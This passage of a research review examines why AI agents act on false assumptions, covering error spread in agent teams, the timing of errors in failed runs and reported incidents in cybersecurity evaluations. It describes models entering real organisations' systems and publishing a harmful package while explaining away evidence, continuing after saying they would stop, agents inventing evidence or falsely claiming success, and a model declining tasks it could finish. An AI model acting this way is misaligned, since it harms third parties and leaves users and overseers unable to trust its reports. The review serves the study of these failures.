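The model also predicts that a small error will grow when βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how strongly the connections between agents reinforce one another. If every agent in a group of n reads all the others, ρ is n − 1. With three agents and the fitted values of β and δ, βρ is about 30 times δ. The criterion is less useful for a strict one-way chain. There, ρ is zero because nothing loops back, but an error can still pass from each agent to the next.

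These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the notice was in the first agent's system-level instructions, which agents normally have good reason to follow. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, which affected the final result in under 12% of runs in most settings. The two tests measured different outcomes, but they suggest that a claim's apparent authority matters as much as the connections between agents.

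How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, a falsehood that began with the coordinator reached every agent. One that began with a worker affected an average of 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other. A worker's mistake could spread only if the coordinator accepted it, but nothing stopped the coordinator's own mistakes from spreading.

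Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on complete tasks from six benchmarks. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. Their best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a team with a coordinator amplifies them 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, based on the text in the agents' logs, and not measures of how often the teams fail. The average success rates are much closer together.

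| Structure | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, with some direct contact between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the second. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio, which is higher than the averages imply for three of the four teams. Independent agents don't send one another messages, so their high score can't come from a falsehood spreading among them. Their outputs go into the final answer side by side, and no agent compares them. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between the teams, the amplification score didn't significantly predict success.

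Teams whose structure included some checking, by a coordinator or by other agents, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, whereas teams of agents working independently made 4.6% more. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' results on coordinators. A coordinator that compares the workers' results can stop a worker's mistake from spreading, but its own mistakes can reach every worker because of its central position.

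Discussion between agents can fail to catch errors even when the agents start with different answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer to 500 that ended correctly. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. A wrong framing of the problem that persisted despite discussion appeared in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. This difference partly follows from how the category is defined, since a group that keeps the wrong framing to the end will rarely reach the right answer. Still, it suggests that whether the group recovers from a mistake matters most.

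Many of the failures developed in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. They made fewer individual reasoning errors in that round but agreed prematurely more often. Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce the failure rate. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often overrode a minority that had the right answer.

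Letting the agents search for information helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. The debates used open-weight models, many of them small, so stronger models may argue more productively. Still, the result makes sense when agents share a false assumption. If seven agents have all read "Amount (EUR)", discussing the payments won't reveal the mistake, and one of them has to open an original invoice to see the dollar sign.

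## When does the error enter, and when does it surface?

The damage from a false assumption depends on how early it enters a run and how long the agent continues before anything shows that the assumption is wrong. Researchers measure both by reading the logs of failed runs and marking where the error entered and where it first showed. They mostly find that the error enters in the first third of the run and shows some time later, but the figures vary with the kind of task and what the researchers count as an error.

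### Three steps in a failed run

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands on a Linux computer. They combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three harnesses, and kept 89 tasks that they could compare across all 21 combinations. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

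The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run. The decisive error is the one that determined the failure, though other errors may have come before it. Lock-in is the step after which they saw no successful recovery. The third is the step where trouble first became visible, such as through an error message or a failed check. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, and half had reached lock-in by about step 12. In half of the runs with a visible sign, it had appeared by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

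In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command that should have found the repository and moved into its folder. The command printed nothing, as it also would have if it had worked, so the agent assumed it was in the right place. By step 6, which the annotators marked as the point of lock-in, it had committed to the wrong folder, and it kept writing pages there without getting an error message. At step 23, it tried to save the finished site with Git, the program that manages repositories, and finally got a message that the folder was not a repository.

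Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that lock-in describes only what they observed. This agent didn't recover, but another might have. Nothing at step 6 prevented this agent from moving the pages to the right folder later, and it could presumably have done so even after step 23.

It is also tempting to subtract one median from the other and conclude that agents usually have five steps to put things right. The median gap between error and lock-in is in fact one step. Imagine three runs with errors at steps 3, 7 and 11, and lock-in at steps 3, 30 and 12. The medians are 7 and 12, but the gaps are 0, 23 and 1, so the median gap is 1. In the real data, error and lock-in fell on the same step in 39% of failed runs, while in a fifth the agent had more than ten steps to recover. (A second model that read the runs as they unfolded rarely flagged a failure before lock-in.)

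The same caution applies to the claim that signs typically emerge about ten steps after the error. That figure comes from subtracting the median step of the error (7) from the median step of the first sign (16), and the second median excludes runs that never showed a sign. The delay in a typical run could be shorter or longer.

### What the decisive errors were

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them.

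| Trigger | Group | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption | Epistemic | 30.7% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | Epistemic | 14.9% |
| Misreading output or an error message | Epistemic | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | Epistemic | 4.1% |
| Acting before a basic check | Epistemic | 3.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | Competence | 24.0% |
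| Failing to carry out a reasonable strategy | Competence | 8.8% |
| External obstacle | Environment | 8.8% |
| Other | Environment | 0.6% |

In this study, an epistemic error is one that the agent could have avoided with information it already had but ignored, forgot or misread. If the agent doesn't know how a tool works, the resulting error counts as a competence error. Epistemic errors caused 57.9% of the failures. They were the largest group for every combination of model and harness, with shares from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in the OpenHands harness to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the Terminus 2 harness.

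"Available" here also includes facts that the agent could have found by looking. In one example, a Gemini agent had to create a shared folder. It put "sudo", which requests administrator rights, in front of its command, and the resulting error showed that the computer had no program called sudo. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder in the wrong place, inside its own home directory.

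That home directory belonged to the administrator account, so the agent almost certainly had full rights all along. Its second command had even shown this. The command was to create the folder and, only if that worked, run another command with sudo. The error came from the sudo part, so the folder already existed in the right place when the agent decided it couldn't create it.

The 30.7% figure probably understates how often a false assumption was involved. An agent that misreads an error message also ends up with a false assumption, and an agent that doesn't know how a tool behaves may well assume something untrue about it. It can be hard to tell whether an agent didn't know something or didn't check it, though the annotators mostly agreed on which was which.

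### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after lock-in. In the rest, the agent kept working. The table gives the main activity in the remaining steps, its share of all steps after lock-in, and how long it typically lasted.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
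| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents waste the most effort when they repair the wrong problem. They have detected that something has gone wrong but misdiagnosed it. Each repair may be sensible given that diagnosis, but it can replace one false assumption with another.

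Agents invented evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, including some where this wasn't the main activity. This is one form of false success, in which an agent reports that a task is done when it is not. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of these inventions began at or after lock-in, and concluded that they are a response to failure rather than its cause. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an agent that invents a result has usually stopped trying to get a real one, which gives annotators a reason to place lock-in there.

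Extra steps seem to help agents little after the first few dozen. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied how many steps agents could take on coding and terminal tasks. GPT-5 solved 38.7% of tasks within 10 steps and 47.1% within 40, but made no further gains even with 150 or more. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 12.7% within 10 steps, 38.0% within 40 and 41.7% within 100, then stopped improving. The researchers found that agents that had committed early to a wrong hypothesis often spent the extra steps on redundant exploration and trial-and-error edits.

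### When a team of agents fails

Wang and colleagues, who analysed the Nova Pro run, also traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, the collection that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web browser and a coder, produced 29 of the 88. CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of GPT-4o agents for each question, produced the other 59.

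For each run, Wang and colleagues looked for the origin, the earliest step at which the agents' state deviated in a way that led to the failure. In the Who&When runs, the median origin came 18% of the way through the run.

In 42% of the 95 runs, the error began when an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In 26%, an agent fabricated something, for example by reporting a search it had never made. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real access key, and the tool then reported success. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped an observation. The remaining errors mostly began with bad handoffs between agents, faulty interfaces or defective briefs. These shares depend heavily on the mix of teams, since fabrication started 39% of CaptainAgent's failures but only 7% of Magentic-One's.

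Of the 95 runs, 68 (72%) contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of these the evidence was already present when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. These 60 runs make up 88% of the 68. In one of them, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

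That 88% is weak evidence of how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains no successful runs. An agent that notices a contradiction and recovers will usually finish the task, so its run won't be in the sample. This selection also explains much of why the agents never fully removed the error in the 34 runs where they responded to a problem. Contradictions are also much easier to find when reading a failed run afterward than while doing the task.

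Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Signs of error appeared about as often in successful runs as in failed ones (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before lock-in. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Some of the difference in response rates is expected, since an agent can hardly recover from an error without responding to something. Still, the comparison suggests that agents can often use contrary evidence, and that they do so less often in runs that fail.

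### How early is early?

Another annotation study, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of work, with 2,518 runs on terminal tasks, repairs to real software projects and analyses of biological data. In a benchmark drawn from these runs, the median first mistake in failed terminal tasks came at step 7, in runs with a median length of 24 steps. For the biological analyses, it came between steps 2 and 3, in runs of about 10. But for software repair, it came more than halfway through, at step 14 of 23.

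The two results of step 7 for terminal tasks don't independently confirm each other, because both teams drew on runs that Li, Yao and colleagues had released. Those runs supplied 71% of the data in *Failure as a Process*, so both teams were looking at many of the same models doing the same tasks.

Mistakes in software repair may come later partly because agents read a lot of code before they change anything. Rahman and colleagues count a mistake only when the agent commits to a decision, so a wrong idea formed while reading doesn't count until the agent settles on it. A different definition can place the error earlier. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that failures in SWE-Agent, a harness for software repair, are concentrated in the early steps and closely linked to initial planning. It reports the same for Magentic-One. In CaptainAgent, failures are spread throughout the run because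 the system assembles a new team for each question, which creates more points where errors can enter.

The studies also mean different things by a visible error. Zhao and colleagues looked for the first observable sign of failure, which usually came late, while Wang and colleagues looked for anything that contradicted the error, which was often present from the start. Both descriptions fit the agent that couldn't find sudo. By step 2, its input contained evidence that it could create the folder, but nothing marked that evidence as a sign of a mistake.

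In another test, Rahman and colleagues checked whether the last step of a failed run looked correct when judged by itself. It did in about 84% of failures on terminal and software tasks. A reviewer who reads only the end of a run can therefore miss the failure, even when the middle shows clear signs of trouble.

Recovery also depends on the task. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. The researchers attribute this to software tests, which can expose an error the agent has overlooked and confirm that a fix works. Within each kind of task, agents that noticed their mistake did almost no better than those that didn't. Both groups solved 76% of the software tasks, while those that noticed solved 18% of the terminal tasks and those that didn't solved 16%. Rahman and colleagues call the results on noticing and recovery directional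 because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

### How reliable are the labels?

All of these timings depend on someone deciding afterwards where a run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. To judge this, the annotator imagines replacing the mistaken action with a correct one and adjusting the later actions to match. If a run has several decisive errors, the annotator chooses the earliest.

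Read literally, this definition makes almost any early mistake decisive, because a run whose later steps are all correct will usually succeed. In practice, annotators have to judge which mistake mattered. This is hard even for experts. The three who labelled Who&When were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels.

Li, Yao and colleagues worked backwards instead. They started from the failed test, found the step that produced the error, and asked what earlier decision had led to it. They repeated this until they found no earlier error responsible. This is a sensible way to look for a cause, but it can favour early origins because the search continues until the annotator can't find an earlier cause.

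Some failures have no single origin. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs, and Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 failed runs. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every failed run, although many of their runs came from the same source as Rahman's. This is probably because the two groups judge errors by different standards. Rahman and colleagues call a step a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, whereas Zhao and colleagues label the error in light of the whole run. A reasonable guess that turns out to be false can therefore be the decisive error by Zhao's standard without being a mistake by Rahman's.

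The most direct test of such labels is to correct the marked step and see whether the run then succeeds. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) did this for 30 failed coding runs. They kept everything before the marked step, replaced the step with a corrected version and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded, which is good evidence that the marked steps mattered to the outcome.

The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show the marked step was the only cause. A correction at a different step might also have worked, and some agents might have succeeded on a second attempt without help. The runs were also unusually favourable cases, because the team kept only failures in which exactly one test failed, to make a single origin easier to identify. This left 102 of 364 candidates.

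The other common check is agreement between annotators, which researchers often measure with Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Zhao and colleagues report at least 0.94 for their three steps, but they use a weighted version that gives credit for near misses. Their annotators also reviewed drafts written by Claude Opus 4.6, so they may have agreed partly because they left the same suggestions unchanged. Rahman and colleagues report 0.73 for the first mistake, and Wang, Xie and Huo report 0.78 for the decisive step.

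In the study of 95 team failures, a Claude model annotated each run once, and nobody measured how well its labels matched those of a human using the same instructions. Wang and colleagues did compare the step it marked as each error's origin with the human label in Who&When. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. The figure was 45% in the longer Magentic-One runs and 66% in the short CaptainAgent runs. But the CaptainAgent runs have a median length of nine steps, and two random guesses in a nine-step run would be that close 31% of the time.

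Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because an origin can come before the step that humans call decisive. In 37 of the 88 runs, the origin the model identified was earlier than that step, usually because the agents' plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption. The comparison therefore partly supports the claim that errors enter early, but it doesn't support the split between decisions, fabrications and misreadings. The researchers expect that a human check would change some of those labels.

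### What could a stronger model change?

The models in these studies are well behind the best ones now available. The 21 combinations of model and harness that Zhao and colleagues tested passed between 19% and 45% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues report a success rate of 81.8% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the benchmark. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if an agent fails on a fifth of its tasks instead of two-thirds, the remaining failures may differ in kind.

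A stronger model could overturn the lock-in finding more easily than the others, because lock-in is the point where particular agents stopped recovering. A model that checked its folder after the failed Git command could have saved the website at step 23, leaving the annotators no lock-in to mark. The long stretches of misdirected repair could also get shorter for the same reason.

The shares of the different causes will probably shift too, but a larger share of epistemic errors wouldn't necessarily mean that agents make more of them. If better models halved the number of competence errors and changed nothing else, failures would fall by about a sixth, and the epistemic share would rise from 58% to 69%.

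Newer models may fail in other ways. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tests agents that must find work for themselves in a simulated workplace and carry it out. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, the highest share of any model, but ranked seventh overall because it declined to finish many of them. In the simulated business systems, agents stopped to ask a question in 28.9% of attempts. They often asked which of two requests about the same account to follow, although the requests were separate tasks and didn't conflict. Assuming a conflict is still a false assumption, but it leads to unfinished work rather than a confident wrong result, and the user finds out at once.

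The test settings limit what these studies can show, even with a better model. In the terminal tasks, an automatic test established whether each run had failed. People who use agents at work may have no such test, so the first visible sign of an error could come much later than step 16, or never. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, and Wang and colleagues excluded seven very long logs, so both studies may underrepresent the longest failures. In 92 of the 95 team runs, no action touched a shared or outside system. These runs can show how an error led to a wrong answer, but they contain almost no evidence about errors that reached a customer or a live database.

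The delay before an error becomes visible may be harder to reduce than lock-in, because it depends partly on the tools. A stronger model might well have checked which folder it was in before building a website there. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much newer than any model in the terminal study, still usually reported a wrong count when using the faulty research catalogue described earlier, whose replies looked normal.

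## Why does the agent not notice that it is wrong?

In most of the team failures described in the previous section, the run contained evidence against the error before it failed. So how an agent uses evidence matters, as well as whether it gets any. A set of incidents at Anthropic in 2026 shows this in unusual detail, because the company later replayed the runs with altered evidence and asked the models what they were doing.

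### A test with a live internet connection

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information, the "flag", on another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that some of these exercises were connected to the open internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built them. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and did not limit where they could look for the flag. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, a model gained access to a real organisation's systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

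Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. It failed to find the flag on its fictional target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real but did not stop. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python code. Early on, it briefly understood the situation correctly, writing that publishing the package would be a real attack if this was the real internet, and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the setting was staged, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. When real systems began to install the package, it took them for scripted characters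 in the exercise.

In the last run, an unreleased research model's target machine shut down partway through. The model searched for the machine and reached the open internet. According to a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September, the model spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) considering whether this internet was real, decided it was a sealed replica, and then entered a real organisation's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

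The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness prevented it from ending the task. The model never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated a third party's machines as part of the exercise.

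### Operational failure or misconduct?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the models' dispositions. The models had been told in the prompt that there was no internet, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that the target was real. But Anthropic also said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed, and that even the research model had gone too far before stopping.

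The company has since revised this view. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named two alignment problems alongside the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It still found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

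METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. Two METR documents from the following months could be mistaken for its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written in August. The other document, published on 5 November, is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) describes it as separate from the investigation.

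The false brief explains how the assumption started, but not why, in Mythos 5's case, it lasted through more than 1,800 actions on the open internet.

### Evidence that never meets the assumption

An agent can understand evidence without considering what it implies about the assumption behind its actions. Opus 4.7 correctly identified a company as real but falsely assumed that it had permission to act. When Anthropic paused the run at various points and asked, the model answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to be there 75% of the time. In replays of key moments, it raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. But it could draw the inference when prompted. When the researchers asked who exactly had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

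In these replays, the researchers took the transcript up to a chosen point, edited it and let the model continue. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of the unedited replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old made almost no difference (67%), because the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those remaining cases the model only read data. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

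Mythos 5 sometimes treated the question of whether the internet was real or simulated as irrelevant. In five places, it responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. This was correct as a narrow technical point, and none of those steps was itself harmful. But it let the model move on without settling the question, which mattered a great deal later.

An experiment with simple games suggests that models may also have trouble combining things they can work out separately. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play against opponents with hidden properties. To check what a model had inferred, they trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a hidden fact from a language model's internal activity just before it acts.

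In one version, the opponent was one of two types that differed in how often they chose each action. For the larger models, the probes identified the type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell below 65% when the types also behaved differently in "blue" and "red" rounds. In a third version, the models had to derive each type's strategy from its payoffs, and accuracy was sometimes close to chance. The versions differed in more than the number of inferences, so the need to combine inferences may not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

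### Explaining the evidence away

Mythos 5 did connect much of the evidence to its assumption, but it interpreted the evidence to fit. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the run itself, the model clearly described a result as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of cases. It attributed 72% to the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%. (The study of snowballing errors described earlier found a similar gap in ChatGPT and GPT-4.)

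Some of this gap is reasonable. The model in the run had a brief saying that everything was simulated, and a good simulation looks real. The copies didn't have that brief, and they had a direct question to answer. But a prior belief should only discount evidence up to a point. Bayes' rule says

odds after = odds before × P(sign if real) / P(sign if simulated)

Suppose the brief puts the odds that the internet is real at 1 to 99, and each sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign raises the odds only to 2 to 99, but ten independent signs raise them to 1,024 to 99, or about ten to one in favour. An agent that dismisses each sign because a simulation could have produced it stays at 1 to 99 however many it sees. The signs in the actual run weren't fully independent, since one very elaborate simulation could account for all of them, so they should have moved the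 agent towards believing the internet was real, but by less than in this example.

The research model gives a fairer comparison because it spent some time trying to work out whether the internet was real. In that time it judged 31% of the evidence to be real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous, while a separate copy judged 66% of the same evidence to be real. The model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays of the deliberation, so the original error wasn't just bad luck. When the researchers later asked whether it had been biased, it admitted at least some bias every time, and in 28% of its answers it reversed its conclusion and said the internet was real.

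Mythos 5's answers also changed during the run in ways the evidence doesn't explain. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That figure fell to around 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went out at about action 1,400, although signs that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout. It jumped to 40% after the harness condensed the transcript for the second time, at about action 1,690. The summary may have reduced the influence of the earlier reasoning by dropping much of it, although the first summary had the opposite effect.

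Questioning the model about this usually made things worse. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When told that this conflicted with continuing, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

This looks like motivated reasoning. The model also admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% versus 13%) when told its answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

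A model can also keep too close to an early view when it has nothing to gain from doing so. Sobotka and colleagues tracked how far models' internal estimates moved after each new observation in a game and compared this with the correct Bayesian change. Llama 3.1's estimates moved by about the right amount at first, but by too little later. By round 10 of the simple games, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen below half its initial value. If agents on long tasks behave the same way, they will give late evidence too little weight.

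### A new action on the old assumption

Evidence sometimes changes what an agent does next without correcting the assumption behind its actions. In one set of replays, Anthropic inserted a line stating that a server was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The research model reacted similarly when it saw only unambiguous evidence of a real internet. In every replay, it left the real systems alone and started searching for simulated ones that might be valid targets.

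Both models had corrected a belief about particular systems but kept the more general assumption that they could still solve the exercise. For the research model this was false, because its assigned target was gone. When the researchers added an instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing the target. So it seems to have been able to recognise that the task had become impossible, but less inclined to act on this when it saw no options except to continue or fail.

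Saying that it wouldn't act against a real target didn't stop the research model either. When asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

Mythos 5 also did the reverse, changing what it said but not what it did. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to about 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs.

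The test in Section 1 for telling a false assumption from a wrong goal is whether correcting the mistake would change what the agent does. Mythos 5's result is mixed. A flat statement that the server was real changed its actions, so the assumption mattered, but strong hints changed only what it said. An agent that cared whether the server was real would have checked after those hints, but Mythos 5 never did so systematically. Anthropic calls the model's assessment of its situation negligent as well as biased, which seems fair.

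### What the model says and what its activity encodes

Nearly all the evidence so far about what these models believed comes from what they wrote. Sobotka and colleagues compared their probes with the models' own answers to the same questions, such as how an opponent tends to play or which card it holds. They used repeated two-action games, a small version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to spot the one who doesn't know a secret word. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

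The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, so it finds the best information available in the model's activity, whether or not the model uses it. The results therefore don't establish that the models knew the answers and failed to report them. To check that the probes weren't simply working out the answers themselves, the researchers trained a similar predictor on the raw facts of the game. It stayed near chance for two of the harder questions, so the models must have worked something out. For the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves, it did almost as well as the probe.

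The researchers then asked how well a player could do with the probe's estimate. If b(a′) is the estimated probability that the opponent plays a′, and u(a, a′) is the payoff for playing a against it, the best choice is the action a that maximises

Σ b(a′) × u(a, a′)

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible actions. Following this rule would have paid more than the models' own play in about 95% of the repeated games. For Llama 3.1, it would have captured 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy. The models' stated beliefs would also have supported better play than they managed, so failing to voice a belief was only part of the problem.

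But some of the lost payoff has nothing to do with beliefs. In the sample game printed in the paper, action B pays more than action A whatever the opponent does (9.6 against 4.2, or 7.9 against 4.4). If payoffs are independent and random, one action dominates in this way in about half of games, and a model that sometimes picks the other one loses points whatever it believes about its opponent. The researchers also found that the models favoured certain action letters. And the prompt required a single-letter reply with no written reasoning, whereas most agents reason at length before they act.

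To test whether the internal estimates influence behaviour, the team altered the models' internal activity to represent a different opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' play in the intended direction in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt affected the models' choice of action more, but didn't reliably raise payoffs.

Anthropic looked for the same kind of mismatch in Mythos 5, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the description contained a sign that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the surrounding text expressed doubt. The tool's descriptions can be false, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same sign would appear in a genuine simulation. Anthropic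 calls the evidence weak and inconclusive, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote.

### The report of success as proof

An agent has to decide whether its task is done, and it can base that decision on its own account of the work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing, mainly using 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the state the task requires. Advani sorted the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs by their wording. The agent claimed success in 36% of them and admitted failure, asked a question or handed the customer over in 44%. The other 21% were unclear. A manual check of 200 messages agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

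False successes made up about 6% of all runs, but their share of failures varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, between 30% and 35% for two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. In these runs, Qwen didn't check the database. It reasoned that the requested action should have worked and then told the customer that it had. At least in this model, more reasoning can evidently improve the justification for a claim without leading the model to check it.

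Advani also examined AppWorld, which imitates everyday apps. Its agents record success or failure in a database field, so no one has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, 75.8% claimed success. These runs came from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and only from the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure. In a typical false success, the agent looked things up repeatedly, changed nothing and declared the task complete. This was more common on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%).

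In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. The simulated telecom customer can check the result independently, which may discourage or correct a false report. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has just one set of tasks where the customer can check.

An agent may report success falsely without believing the report. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents that move around simulated spaces, describes runs in which the agent reported success after making no progress. The agent may have misjudged the situation, or it may use the report just to end the task, and the test can't distinguish the two. The AppWorld designs that Advani left out seem to do the latter, since they recorded success every time they finished. When such a report is false, it gives the user a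 false assumption, even if the agent isn't acting on one itself.

Browser agents can declare a task complete when it has failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) planted faults in web tasks and ran six agents that read pages as text. Four of them declared completion in 99–100% of their runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of their runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged confirmation and stopped at step 5 without checking the order.

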